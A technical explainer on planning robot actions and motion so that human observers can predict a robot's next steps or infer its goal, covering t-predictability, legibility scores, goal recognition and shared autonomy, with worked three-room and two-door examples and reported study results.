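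The system's judgements correlated better with people's than did those of larger models that reasoned entirely in words, including OpenAI's o3. When Ying and colleagues kept the written model but asked Gemini to draw the conclusions itself, the judgements matched people's significantly less well. This supports using a language model to write the observer model and a conventional planner to draw conclusions from it. The designer can also inspect the PDDL file to check, for example, whether the observer in it believes that the robot can climb the ramp. But participants in these experiments judged goals, beliefs and costs, and did not forecast the agent's next steps. Before relying on such an observer for predictability, a designer would still have to stop some plans partway, ask people what comes next, and compare their answers with the model's.

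## Choosing a plan whose remaining steps can be guessed

With an observer model, a planner can estimate how likely a person is to guess the rest of each possible plan. Sometimes the shortest plan is also the easiest to guess. For the parcel robot, no order is easier to guess after the first delivery than the shortest round (A, B, C, home). In other layouts, the start of the shortest plan leaves several good ways to finish, so the planner has to choose between a short plan and a predictable one.

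### The objective

For a plan with actions a₁ to a_T, Fisac and colleagues write t-predictability as:

$$P_t(\text{plan}) = P(a_{t+1}, \dots, a_T \mid \text{start}, \text{goal}, a_1, \dots, a_t)$$

A t-predictable planner picks the plan with the highest value among all those that reach the goal. Under the Boltzmann model, this value is the plan's weight (the exponential of minus beta times its cost) divided by the total weight of every plan that begins with the same t actions. If the cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, the cost of the prefix appears in every term and cancels out. This leaves only the completions:

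$$P_t(\text{plan}) = \frac{e^{-\beta \times \text{cost of the actual completion}}}{\sum_{\text{all completions}} e^{-\beta \times \text{cost of the completion}}}$$

For a given prefix, the bottom of the fraction is the same whichever completion the robot takes, so the cheapest completion always has the highest score. The planner can therefore go through the possible prefixes, finish each one in the cheapest way, and compare the scores. If Δᵢ is the extra cost of the i-th alternative to the cheapest completion, the score simplifies to:

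$$P_t = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_i e^{-\beta \Delta_i}}$$

The score is high when the best completion is much more efficient than every alternative. The planner therefore chooses both parts of the plan together: it looks for a beginning that leaves one completion clearly better than the rest, and then carries out that completion. Planning for legibility is different because the goal is fixed in advance, and the planner can change only how it reaches that goal.

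Fisac and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to visit five targets. The shortest route starts at target 5. Target 4 is then the obvious next stop, but the order of the last three is unclear. If the robot starts at target 1 instead, an observer can guess with high probability that it will go on to 2, 3, 4 and 5.

If the robot cannot carry out the completion that looks most efficient to the observer, it must choose one with a lower score. The measure is also strict, since a guess with two targets swapped counts as wrong. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) instead scores predictions one step at a time, which better suits tasks with uncertain outcomes.

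### A robot with three rooms to visit

Suppose a robot has to visit rooms 1, 2 and 3, and can finish in any of them. Room 1 is 1 minute from the robot's starting point in one direction. Rooms 2 and 3 are 2 and 2.2 minutes away in the other direction. Travel takes 3 minutes between rooms 1 and 2, 3.2 minutes between rooms 1 and 3, and 1 minute between rooms 2 and 3. The observer knows all this and has a beta of 1 per minute.

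| Order | Total minutes | Probability of guessing the whole order before any move | Probability of guessing the rest after the first room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2-3 | 5.0 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 1-3-2 | 5.2 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 3-2-1 | 6.2 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| 2-3-1 | 6.2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 2-1-3 | 8.2 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 3-1-2 | 8.4 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The last column is the 1-predictability. The shortest order is 1-2-3. After room 1, the robot can finish by visiting 2 and then 3, which takes 4.0 minutes, or 3 and then 2, which takes 4.2. The observer can barely tell these apart:

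$$P_1(\text{1-2-3}) = \frac{e^{-4.0}}{e^{-4.0} + e^{-4.2}} \approx 0.55$$

If the robot starts with room 3, it can finish in 4.0 minutes by going next door to room 2 and then to room 1. The other completion, room 1 and then room 2, takes 6.2 minutes:

$$P_1(\text{3-2-1}) = \frac{e^{-4.0}}{e^{-4.0} + e^{-6.2}} \approx 0.90$$

A 1-predictable planner therefore chooses 3-2-1, although it takes 1.2 minutes longer than the shortest order. If the observer has to guess before the robot moves, however, 1-2-3 is more predictable than 3-2-1, with a probability of 0.40 compared with 0.12.

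The two columns are related because the probability of guessing a whole order is the probability of guessing the first room times the probability of guessing the rest. For 1-2-3 this is 0.73 × 0.55, and for 3-2-1 it is 0.13 × 0.90. The observer considers room 3 the least likely first stop, but once the robot has gone there, the rest of the order is easy to guess.

### Counting the completions instead

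A robot that uses Sreedharan and colleagues' method picks each action to leave as few possible completions as it can. This doesn't help in the three-room task, because two completions remain whichever room the robot visits first. The count also depends on the prefix, not the whole plan, so the robot can't use it to choose how to continue. After room 3, the robot could go to room 1, even though the observer had given that move a probability of only 0.10.

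A designer can improve the count by excluding completions above a cost limit, but the result then depends on the limit. If the limit is 10% above the lowest completion cost, two completions remain after room 1 and one after room 3, so the count selects the same opening as 1-predictability. If the limit is 60% above, two remain in both cases, and the count again can't distinguish the openings.

In larger tasks, the limit matters far more. *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (Speck, Hecher and colleagues, 2025) presents Planalyst, a tool that counts the plans for a classical planning task up to a given length, and compares it with other planners on 1,094 benchmark tasks. The median number of plans was above 100 when the limit was the best known plan length for each task, and above a million when the limit was 1.5 times that length. The two medians come from partly different tasks, since the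 planners finished fewer tasks at the looser limit, but a raw count clearly reflects the limit as much as it reflects the observer.

Planalyst can also calculate what share of the plans contain a particular action at a particular step. This share treats every plan within the limit as equally likely, as a Boltzmann observer with a beta of zero would. If all actions have the same cost, a designer could count the plans of each length and multiply each count by the Boltzmann weight for that length. Adding the results would give the denominator of t-predictability without listing the plans.

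### How much extra cost is worth paying

A planner that maximises only t-predictability will accept any extra cost for a small gain. To prevent this, a designer can subtract a penalty:

$$\text{score} = \log P_1 - \lambda \times \text{extra cost}$$

Lambda sets how much predictability the planner must gain for each extra minute. The logarithm of 0.55 is about −0.60 and the logarithm of 0.90 is about −0.11, so the longer route, 3-2-1, gains 0.49 for its extra 1.2 minutes. The planner takes it when lambda is below 0.49 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.41. At that value, each extra minute must multiply the chance of a correct guess by about 1.5.

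The threshold depends on the observer's beta. With a beta of 10, the observer guesses the rest of the shortest route, 1-2-3, with a probability of 0.88. The longer route is then only a little easier to guess, and the planner takes it only if lambda is below about 0.11. With a beta of zero, the observer gives both completions a probability of 0.5 after any first room, so a longer route is no easier to guess.

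Lambda is hard to set directly, but a designer may know how much time a wrong guess wastes. The longer route raises the chance of a correct guess by 0.35 and takes 1.2 minutes more. If the robot's time is as valuable as the person's, the longer route is worth taking when a wrong guess wastes more than about 3.4 minutes of the person's time. A wrong guess could waste that much if the person has to prepare each room before the robot arrives, but not if they are only curious.

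Other researchers weigh predictability against cost differently, which can lead a planner to choose a different plan. Zhang and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of the plan's cost and its difference from the plan the person expects. In the three-room task, 1-2-3 has the lowest cost and is also the most expected plan, so it has the lowest sum at any weighting. A planner using this kind of formula can't choose an unexpected beginning that makes the remaining steps clear.

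Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, train agents to maximise their reward minus a constant times their entropy rate. The entropy rate is the average uncertainty about the agent's next state, given its past states. It is lowest when an agent follows the same path every time, whatever that path is. A robot that always visited the rooms in the slowest order, 3-1-2, would therefore have the lowest possible entropy rate. Someone who had watched it for a month could easily predict its next room, but a first-time visitor could not. The entropy rate can be calculated without a model of the observer's beliefs, so it is a sensible choice when the observers see the robot every day.

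### How many actions the observer sees first

The best value of t depends on when the person has to act on their prediction. In 176 of the 270 random layouts that Fisac and colleagues generated, the planners for t = 0, 1 and 2 chose three different routes. A designer who picks the wrong t will therefore often get the wrong plan.

When t is 0, the observer has seen nothing, and the planner takes the route the observer thinks is fastest. When t is too large, the measure stops being useful. After the planner has visited two of the three rooms, only one completion is left, so every order has a 2-predictability of 1, including the one that takes 8.4 minutes.

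Sometimes a designer doesn't know how much the person will have seen before guessing. For example, the person watching the three-room robot may or may not notice its first stop. If the chance that they notice it is above about 44%, they are more likely to guess 3-2-1 than 1-2-3. Below that, the shortest route is also easier to guess.

Opening moves can look irrational because the cost of the prefix cancels out of the objective. Without a cost penalty, the three-room robot could drive round the building for 20 minutes before entering room 3. Sreedharan and colleagues describe situations in which people don't mind strange behaviour during the first few steps. Using t-predictability means assuming that people never mind it.

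A strange move may also make the observer doubt their model of the robot, but a little doubt does little harm in the three-room task. Suppose the observer gives a starting probability of 0.05 to M₀, the hypothesis that none of their models is correct, and that M₀ makes all six orders equally likely. When the robot goes to room 3 first, the probability of M₀ rises to 0.12, and the probability of guessing the rest falls from 0.90 to 0.85, still well above the 0.55 for the shortest route. But doubt grows with every further odd move. In an online experiment by Fisac and colleagues, the 2-predictable robot's opening moves confused and frustrated some participants.

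Fisac and colleagues suspect that a weighted combination of several values of t would work best in practice. The cost penalty already produces one. Each extra minute lowers the logarithm of 0-predictability by beta, so penalising extra cost has the same effect as giving some weight to an observer who hasn't seen anything yet:

$$\log P_1 - \lambda \times \text{extra cost} = \log P_1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta} \log P_0 + \text{constant}$$

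In the three-room task, if the two weights add up to 1, the planner takes the longer route when the weight on t = 0 is below about 0.29.

### Summing only the cheapest completions

The sum over all completions can be very long. A robot with five targets left has 120 possible orders, and one with 15 left has about 1.3 trillion. Less efficient completions have exponentially smaller weights, so Fisac and colleagues add up only the few most efficient ones. They need at least two, because if the sum contained only the most efficient completion, that completion would score 1 after every prefix.

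For tasks that involve visiting targets in some order, branch and bound finds the lowest-cost routes without listing every route. It splits the possible routes into groups and calculates a lower limit on the cost of any route in each group. If a group's limit is higher than the costs of the best routes found so far, the method discards the whole group. With n targets left, the time needed to find a fixed number of routes grows in proportion to n³ × 2ⁿ, while the number of possible orders grows as n factorial. The time saved matters mainly for long tasks, because a computer can sum over every possible completion when only four or five targets are left, which may be as many as a person can think through.

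Fisac and colleagues tested the approximation on their 270 layouts, using only the two lowest-cost completions. The planner chose the same plan as with the full sum in 242 layouts for t = 1 and in 263 for t = 2. In the remaining layouts, the t-predictability of its choice was 99% of the best possible on average and 89.5% in the worst case. Agreement was probably better for t = 2 because fewer completions remain after two stops, so the short sum leaves out less.

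Two terms were enough here partly because routes between randomly placed targets rarely have exactly the same length. Ties are common in many other tasks. *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022) gives the example of a drone that has to photograph two places and can do so in either order at the same total cost. If a robot had 24 completions of equal cost, an observer would guess the right one with a probability of about 0.04, but the two-term sum would give 0.5. The sum would also give 0.5 for a prefix that left only two such completions, so the planner could not use it to pick the more predictable prefix.

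For a task written in PDDL, a designer can get the lowest-cost completions from a top-k planner, which returns the k plans with the lowest cost. The designer makes the state after the prefix the new starting state and runs the planner on the observer's version of the task. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) describes SymK as the state of the art among these planners. Top-k planners usually allow plans that visit the same state more than once, so a task can have infinitely many plans, some with pointless loops that no observer would expect. Fisac and colleagues avoid infinite sums by limiting the length of a plan.

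Even without ties, longer completions can matter if there are enough of them. Suppose a task has 100 completions of 20 steps and a million of 30, and beta is 1 per step. Each long completion has only about 0.00005 of the weight of a short one, but together they weigh about 45% as much as all the short ones. The results of Speck and colleagues suggest that growth of this order is not unusual in planning benchmarks. A designer who uses a short sum can check it by doubling the number of completions it includes and seeing whether the planner's choice changes.

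### Smooth motion

A moving arm or vehicle doesn't choose from a list of completions, because it can follow infinitely many slightly different paths. Fisac and colleagues adapt t-predictability to motion by replacing the sum with an integral over all the remaining paths ξ from the current position to the goal:

$$P(\xi \mid \text{goal, path so far}) = \frac{e^{-\beta c(\xi)}}{\int e^{-\beta c(\hat{\xi})} \, d\hat{\xi}}$$

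The integral is hard to compute exactly, so they approximate the cost of paths close to the best remaining path ξ*. The cost rises in every direction from ξ*, and the Hessian H, a matrix of second derivatives, records how steeply:

$$c(\hat{\xi}) \approx c(\xi^*) + \tfrac{1}{2} (\hat{\xi} - \xi^*)^{\top} H \, (\hat{\xi} - \xi^*)$$

The cost of the best path then cancels, as the cost of the prefix did before. This leaves the integral of a bell curve, which shrinks as the determinant of H grows. The robot should therefore move to a position from which the best path to the goal has the largest possible Hessian determinant. From there, even small departures from the best path add a lot to the cost, so the observer has little reason to expect them.

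If the path can vary in only one direction, the observer's uncertainty about it has a standard deviation of 1/√(βH). Making the cost curve four times as sharply halves the uncertainty. This is why, in Fisac and colleagues' example, a robot that can go through either of two passages takes the narrower one, where its path has less room to vary.

The approximation covers only paths close to the best one. If the narrow passage leads to a fork with two equally short branches, an observer can't tell which branch the robot will take, but the Hessian of one branch contains no information about the other. A planner for a building with many forks would need to compare the branches as separate completions first, and use the Hessian only for the motion within each branch.

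### Comparing a plan with an outside forecast

Robots and self-driving cars often already have a model that predicts where others will go. Chiva Gil, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Awareness For Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination*, also use such a model to predict the vehicle that carries it. The vehicle asks the model what others are likely to expect of it, and pays a penalty for plans that differ from this forecast. The total cost of a plan is:

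$$J = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \left[ J_k + \gamma^k \, w \, \mathrm{KL}(q_k \,\|\, p_k) \right]$$

J_k is the ordinary cost of step k. The planned position at that step is a narrow bell curve, q_k, and the forecast is another distribution, p_k. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much q_k and p_k differ and is zero when they are identical. The weight w sets how important predictability is. The discount γ, which is less than 1, makes later steps count less because the forecast will have changed by the time the vehicle reaches them.

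A t-predictable planner chooses its first actions to change what the observer expects, whereas with the method of Chiva Gil and colleagues, the vehicle moves towards what the model already predicts, which may be wrong. In one simulation, a robot had to reach one of two goals, and the simulated observer initially gave the other goal a probability of 0.7. With a moderate weight, the robot gradually corrected the observer's belief. With a weight of 20 or 40, it moved so much like a robot heading for the wrong goal that the observer's mistaken belief grew stronger, and the robot never completed its task.

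The method works best when several plans are equally good and everyone has to settle on the same one. In one test, robots at the corners of a square each had to swap places with the robot diagonally opposite, and all had to pass on the same side. Chiva Gil and colleagues measured how much each robot revised its plan from one moment to the next. Over 50 runs, the average revision fell from 2.12 with no weight on predictability to 0.52 with a weight of 2.5. Doubling the weight to 5 lowered it only to 0.50.

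Two simulated traffic scenes showed a larger practical benefit. Without the penalty, cars got stuck waiting for each other in 9 of 30 runs at a T-junction and in 22 of 30 runs where two lanes merged. With a penalty weight of 2.5 or 5, they never got stuck. In the lane merge, the merging car consistently gave way, as human drivers usually do, although the planning problem did not favour either car. However, the cars revised their plans more than they did without the penalty. Chiva Gil and colleagues attribute this to forecasts that did not follow the shape of the road. Stuck cars also have little to revise, which may have lowered the revision figures for the runs without the penalty.

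In the last experiment, one simulated car drove through recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, using a prediction model trained on human drivers. The table gives the share of 30 runs that ended in a collision and the average distance the car covered.

| Scene | Collisions at weight 0 | At 75 | At 120 | Distance at weight 0 | At 75 | At 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First crossing | 43% | 0% | 0% | 75 m | 68 m | 56 m |
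| Second crossing | 87% | 0% | 23% | 76 m | 55 m | 38 m |
| Intersection | 27% | 0% | 0% | 70 m | 73 m | 72 m |
| Emergency | 53% | 0% | 0% | 61 m | 69 m | 60 m |

A weight of 75 removed the collisions in all four scenes. Raising it to 120 made the car slower in every scene and caused some collisions again in the second crossing. These weights are much larger than in the earlier tests because of the scale of the other costs, so a designer has to tune the weight for each planner and prediction model. The car's path was also closer to the human driver's in every scene when the weight was above zero.

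These are large improvements over a weak starting point, a planner that collided in 87% of runs. The other cars followed their recordings and could not react, so the experiment can't show whether real drivers would have found the car easier to anticipate. Its safer driving may have come mostly from imitating the human drivers in the training data.

The method also relies on the vehicle's prediction model being close to what others expect. Chiva Gil and colleagues suggest that robots in one warehouse could share a model, and that carmakers could agree on one as an industry standard. If each manufacturer used its own model, a car might closely follow a prediction that no other road user had made.

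## Making the goal clear when the observer does not know it

A t-predictable planner assumes that the observer knows the goal. A visitor who sees a delivery robot set off across a lobby often doesn't, and must work out where it is going before predicting its route. Suppose the visitor thinks two destinations are equally likely, and the best routes to them diverge at the next step. Even if the visitor knows exactly which route the robot would take to each destination, they have only a 50% chance of predicting that step.

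The movement people expect most can leave them unsure of the robot's goal for a long time. When two possible goals lie in nearly the same direction, most of the efficient path to one is also a good way to reach the other. To reveal its goal sooner, the robot has to take a less efficient path that would make little sense if it were heading for the other goal.

### Scoring a movement by how early it reveals the goal

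Dragan and Srinivasa turn this idea into a score by applying inverse planning to motion. Let S be the robot's starting point, Q its current position and G a possible goal. The likelihood, P(S → Q | G), is the share of all paths from S to G that begin with the movement seen so far, with each path counted by its Boltzmann weight. (The formula has no beta, which amounts to setting it to 1.) There are infinitely many paths, so Dragan and Srinivasa approximate each total using only the lowest-cost path. If C(S → Q) is the cost of the movement so far, and V_G(Q) is the cost of the best path from Q to G, then Bayes' rule gives:

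$$P(G \mid S \to Q) \propto \frac{e^{-C(S \to Q) - V_G(Q)}}{e^{-V_G(S)}} \times P(G)$$

The formula compares the best path to G that includes the movement so far with the best path to G overall. But the cost of the movement so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels when the planner scales the probabilities to add up to 1:

$$P(G \mid S \to Q) \propto e^{V_G(S) - V_G(Q)} \times P(G)$$

The exponent is the progress the robot has made towards G. If all the goals were equally plausible at the start, this observer favours the goal the robot has made the most progress towards.

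The legibility score is the average probability of the real goal, G*, over the whole movement, which lasts for a time T and passes through position ξ(t) at time t:

$$\text{legibility} = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid S \to \xi(t)) \, f(t) \, dt}{\int f(t) \, dt}, \qquad f(t) = T - t$$

The weight f(t) falls steadily to zero, so a movement scores highly if it makes the goal clear early.

### A robot and two doors

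Suppose a robot is crossing an open lobby to the right-hand of two doors 3 metres apart. It starts 9.1 metres from each door, and the observer initially thinks it is equally likely to be heading for either. Routes are measured by their length in metres, and the distances are invented. The table compares three routes using the observer's beliefs one third and two thirds of the way through the trip, and gives the earlier beliefs twice the weight of the later ones.

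| Route | Total length | Distance left to right / left door at one third | Probability of right door | Distance left to right / left door at two thirds | Probability of right door | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 9.1 | 6.1 / 6.3 | 0.55 | 3.0 / 3.9 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Wide | 9.8 | 6.0 / 6.9 | 0.71 | 3.2 / 5.0 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Very wide | 15.1 | 7.5 / 9.6 | 0.89 | 5.4 / 8.1 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

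When the robot takes the direct route, the observer can hardly tell which door it is heading for after a third of the trip. Swinging out to the right makes the goal as clear by that point as it would be after two thirds of the direct route, and adds only 0.7 metres to the trip.

A planner can find such a route by starting from the direct path and repeatedly making small changes that raise the score. Maximising the score leads the planner to exaggerate its movements, as animators do to make theirs readable, although Dragan and Srinivasa did not program exaggeration into it. The closer together the goals are, the more the planner exaggerates. If three goals are in a row and the robot is heading for the middle one, the direct path is already the most legible, because swinging to either side would suggest a neighbouring goal. The planner may also take the robot closer to an obstacle than people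 would expect, if that helps to distinguish the goals.

### How far to exaggerate

The very wide route has the highest score in the table, but it is 6 metres longer than the direct one. Many people would wonder whether the robot was going to either door. The model can't represent this doubt, because the distance travelled so far cancels out and the observer considers only the listed goals. In Dragan and Srinivasa's own two-goal example, which penalizes squared speed instead of distance, the score keeps rising as the robot swings farther out.

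They therefore limit the cost of the whole path and let the planner maximise legibility only within that limit. They call the permitted paths a trust region, because they trust the observer model only for those paths. They write the limit as β, but it is unrelated to the rationality coefficient. A limit of 10 metres in the lobby would allow the wide route and exclude the very wide one. They acknowledge that the limit doesn't correct the observer model. A designer could instead add a hypothesis like M₀, so that the simulated observer can also conclude that none of the listed goals is right.

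To test the score, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online. Some rated how well a reach matched their expectations, with the results described earlier. The others watched a dot, the robot HERB or a human arm reach for one of two neighbouring objects, and stopped the video as soon as they knew which one. They got more points the earlier they answered correctly, and none for a wrong answer. People averaged 6.75 points for the legible reach and 5.73 for the predictable one, while random guesses at random times would have averaged 2.5. The difference was statistically significant, but the type of reach accounted for only about 2% of the variation in points. The benefit was weakest for the human arm, whose target people identified accurately but more slowly, perhaps because even a slightly odd human movement makes people hesitate.

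A second experiment tested the limit by comparing the dot's direct path with six others, whose cost limits doubled each time from 10 to 320. Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 320 people, showed each one a single path in slow motion, and kept 297 responses. All the paths with a limit of 20 or more scored significantly higher than the direct path. The average score peaked at a limit of 40 and did not fall significantly after that, although Dragan and Srinivasa had expected it to fall.

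However, the score did not show what most people were thinking midway through the most exaggerated path, because they either answered almost immediately or waited until the end. In a follow-up study, Dragan and Srinivasa showed 90 people only the first half of a path and asked them to guess the goal and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. Confidence, with wrong guesses counted against it, was higher at a limit of 40 than on the direct path or at a limit of 320. People were also much more likely at 320 than at 40 to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) had already reported a loss of confidence outside the trust region.

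The evidence that too much exaggeration does harm therefore comes from a fairly small study of a moving dot that was stopped at one moment. It is still a good reason to set a limit, since legibility had already stopped improving by 40. But a designer can't reuse that number, because it depends on how the cost is calculated. Dragan and Srinivasa suspect that human-like movement needs a tighter limit.

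Later researchers have mostly changed how robots produce legible motion. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, a 2026 paper on robot motion, describes a shift from optimising a hand-written objective to learning from data. Some of these learning methods use diffusion models, which generate a movement by gradually removing noise from a random one. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* presents a method that lets a designer choose any level of legibility, but its experiments cover only simulated reaching and involve no human participants.

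*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites earlier studies in which legible motion made people feel safer and more comfortable around a robot and trust it more. People sometimes need to know something other than the robot's destination, such as which side it will pass them on in a hallway. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) compares robots that signal their passing side with robots that signal their destination.

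### Recognising the goal of a plan

A task planner chooses a sequence of actions rather than a path through space. An observer can check how well the actions so far fit a plan for each possible goal, and a program that does this is called a goal recogniser. An early method, which Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner published in 2009, compares the best plan for each goal with the best plan that also contains the observed actions in the right order. If the two plans are equally good, the goal is still possible. If including the observed actions makes the plan worse, the recogniser rules the goal out.

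The 2009 method is too strict for anyone who makes mistakes. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), Ramírez and Geffner describe someone who takes a slightly wasteful route to one of six goals on an 11 by 11 grid. The 2009 method rules out all six goals, including the right one. The 2010 method gives each goal a probability. Several goals are plausible early in the walk, and only the right one remains likely by step 11.

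The newer method also makes a different comparison. For each goal G, it finds the cheapest plan that contains the observed actions O, and the cheapest plan that does not. If the costs of these plans are c(G, O) and c(G, not O), the likelihood of the observed actions is:

$$P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta \, [c(G, O) - c(G, \text{not } O)]}}$$

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal, as before.

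Ramírez and Geffner show why the change matters with the example of an agent that can move only up, down, left and right. Its three possible goals are all above the starting point, one straight up, one to the left and one to the right. The agent's first step is up, which fits a shortest plan for every goal, so the 2009 method can't be used to distinguish between them. But an agent going to the left or right goal could have started with a sideways step without lengthening its path, while for an agent going straight up, a sideways step would have added two steps. With a beta of 1, the likelihood of the upward step is 0.88 for the middle goal and 0.5 for each of the others. If the goals were equally likely to begin with, the middle goal now has a probability of 0.47 and the others 0.27 each.

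An ordinary planner can find both plans. Ramírez and Geffner add a fact to the problem that becomes true once the agent has carried out all the observed actions in order. They then run the planner twice for each goal, once requiring this fact to be true at the end and once requiring it to be false.

The method compares only the best plan that includes the observed actions with the best plan that does not, however many other plans there are. If four plans for a goal are equally good and only one includes the observed actions, the recogniser assigns those actions a probability of one half, even though three of the four plans do not include them.

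The choice of planner also affects the recogniser's speed and accuracy. In one set of problems, the recogniser had to identify which of 20 words someone was spelling with blocks. With half the actions visible, an optimal planner took an average of 1,423 seconds per problem, and the right word was always among the recogniser's top candidates. A fast planner that stopped at the first plan it found took 53 seconds, but the right word was among the top candidates in only 54% of problems. These timings are from 2010 and computers are much faster now, but speed still matters when a robot has to run the recogniser on many possible plans before it moves.

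### Legible plans from ordinary planners

Persiani and Hellström use a goal recogniser to choose a legible plan for any task written in PDDL. Their method has four steps:

1. A diverse planner, which looks for plans that differ from one another, produces a set of k plans that reach the real goal.
2. The robot translates the plans and the possible goals into its model of what the observer believes.
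3. For every prefix of every plan, a goal recogniser estimates the probability of each goal. The legibility of the plan is the average, over all its prefixes, of how closely these probabilities match certainty about the real goal.
4. The robot subtracts a penalty, γ times the cost of the plan, and chooses the plan with the highest result.

The recogniser makes the same comparison as Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 method, but uses a ratio instead of a strict test:

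$$R = \frac{\text{cost of the cheapest plan for the goal}}{\text{cost of the cheapest plan that also contains the observed actions}}$$

R is 1 when the observed actions waste nothing, and falls as they waste more. A Boltzmann formula turns the ratios into probabilities. Because R is a ratio, two wasted steps reduce it more when the plan is short. It falls to 0.67 if the shortest plan has 4 steps, but only to 0.95 if it has 40. This may be closer to how people judge waste than the number of wasted steps alone. However, R is 1 for all three goals after the upward step in Ramírez and Geffner's example, so this recogniser could not rank the middle goal above the other two.

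Using an ordinary planner saves the designer from building a special one, but it may take a lot of computation. With 200 candidate plans of 20 steps and four possible goals, scoring all the prefixes may take up to 16,000 planner runs. The method also cannot choose a plan that the diverse planner did not generate.

Persiani and Hellström tested the method on ten problems from each of nine standard planning domains, with four possible goals per problem. The table shows some results for 200 candidate plans and an observer who sees every action. Each figure is a ratio to the value for the lowest-cost plan, so 1.00 means no change.

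| Domain | Legibility, no penalty | Plan length, no penalty | Legibility, γ = 0.01 | Plan length, γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Ferry | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Blocks | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the campus, a plan 10% longer is 32% more legible, but on the grid, a plan 35% longer is almost no more legible. Without a penalty, the chosen plans in logistics and blocks are several times longer than necessary, because repeating certain loops of actions keeps raising the score. The averaging may contribute to this. If the goal becomes clear halfway through a plan, adding steps during which it stays clear raises the average without helping the observer learn the goal sooner. Giving more weight to early steps, which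 the definition allows, would reduce the incentive to add such steps.

The penalty matters more when the search considers more candidates. Without a penalty, doubling the candidates from 100 to 200 raised the average legibility gain across all nine domains from 1.43 to 1.54, but also raised the average plan length from 1.47 to 2.09 times the minimum. A penalty of γ = 0.1 kept plans at about the minimum length but removed nearly all the legibility gain, so a designer has to tune γ for each domain.

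The gains also depend on how much the observer sees. Persiani and Hellström simulated an observer that misses some actions or details. When 80% were missing, the gain in logistics fell from 3.08 to 1.15, while in intrusion detection it rose from 1.00 to 1.16. They conclude that it is hard to predict how legibility will behave on real data. All these observers were programs, so the results don't show that people would recognise the goals sooner.

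The work in Persiani and Hellström's paper dates from about 2021, although the paper lists its links as last visited in October 2026. Persiani's doctoral thesis, *Expressing and Recognizing Intentions* (2022), lists the paper as accepted for a planning and robotics workshop in 2021. An earlier copy, with links last visited in August 2021, contains the same algorithm and results.

### Putting communication before the task

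All of Persiani and Hellström's candidate plans reach the goal, but in *Action Selection for Transparent Planning*, MacNally, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2018) let the planner temporarily set its task aside to communicate the goal. After each action, their planner estimates what the observer believes and looks for the next action that will bring those beliefs closest to the truth. It continues until the estimated beliefs make the real goal clearly more probable than the others, which means a probability of at least 0.75 when there are two possible goals.

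In one example, a robot has to spell BASH with lettered blocks, and the observer knows only that the word is either BASH or HABS. The shortest plan for either word begins by moving the H to the table, which doesn't show which word is the goal. The planner instead picks up the S, which makes sense only if the word is BASH, and then spells ASH on top of the B. This makes the word obvious but leaves the B at the bottom, so the robot has to take the stack apart again to spell BASH.

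MacNally and colleagues compared their transparent planner with LAMA, a standard planner that pursues only the task, in nine domains. When the simulated observer used Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method, the transparent planner made its goal clear in 44% to 85% as many actions as LAMA on average, depending on the domain. These figures don't include any extra actions needed afterwards to complete the task.

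The advantage disappeared with an observer that looked for landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. The transparent planner was about as fast as LAMA in some domains, but needed nearly twice as many actions in intrusion detection because its detours delayed the landmark actions. The planner had been designed for observers who compare costs, and the experiment did not test which kind of observer people resemble. A designer who doesn't know how people will interpret the robot should at least test its plans on more than one observer model.

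### Showing the user what the robot has understood

In shared control, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot infers which object they want and helps them reach it. The user knows the goal but doesn't know whether the robot has inferred it correctly. If a tissue and a cup lie in the same direction, the robot's help looks the same for both, so the user has to keep steering in case the robot has chosen the wrong one. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses legible motion to show the user which object the robot has inferred.

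The user may change direction at any time, so planning a whole path in advance is of little use. Liu and colleagues score single movements instead. They ask how likely a user would be to make a given movement if they wanted the inferred object, and how likely if they wanted the most easily confused alternative:

$$\text{legibility of a movement} = \log \frac{P(\text{movement} \mid \text{inferred goal})}{P(\text{movement} \mid \text{most likely alternative})}$$

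Many times a second, the robot picks the movement with the best combination of legibility and closeness to the inferred object.

The robot also takes more control as it becomes more confident. Near the object, the user's share of control is 0.6 when the robot's confidence is 0.6 or less, 0.4 when it is 0.8, and 0.2 when the robot is certain. If the user lets go of the joystick, the robot takes over completely. Liu and colleagues intend this division of control to signal how sure the robot is. But far from the object, the user's share stays at 0.6 however confident the robot is, so a user who feels little help can't tell whether the robot is unsure or just far away. The researchers did not ask participants how confident they thought the robot was.

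Twenty people tried the system in a simulation with two goals close together. Halfway through each trial, the program paused and asked which goal the robot had inferred. With standard assistance, participants answered correctly in 54% of trials, little better than guessing. They answered correctly in 96% of trials at a medium legibility setting and 99% at a high one. Participants rated the high setting the most intuitive but no better for collaboration than the medium one, and some found it too assertive.

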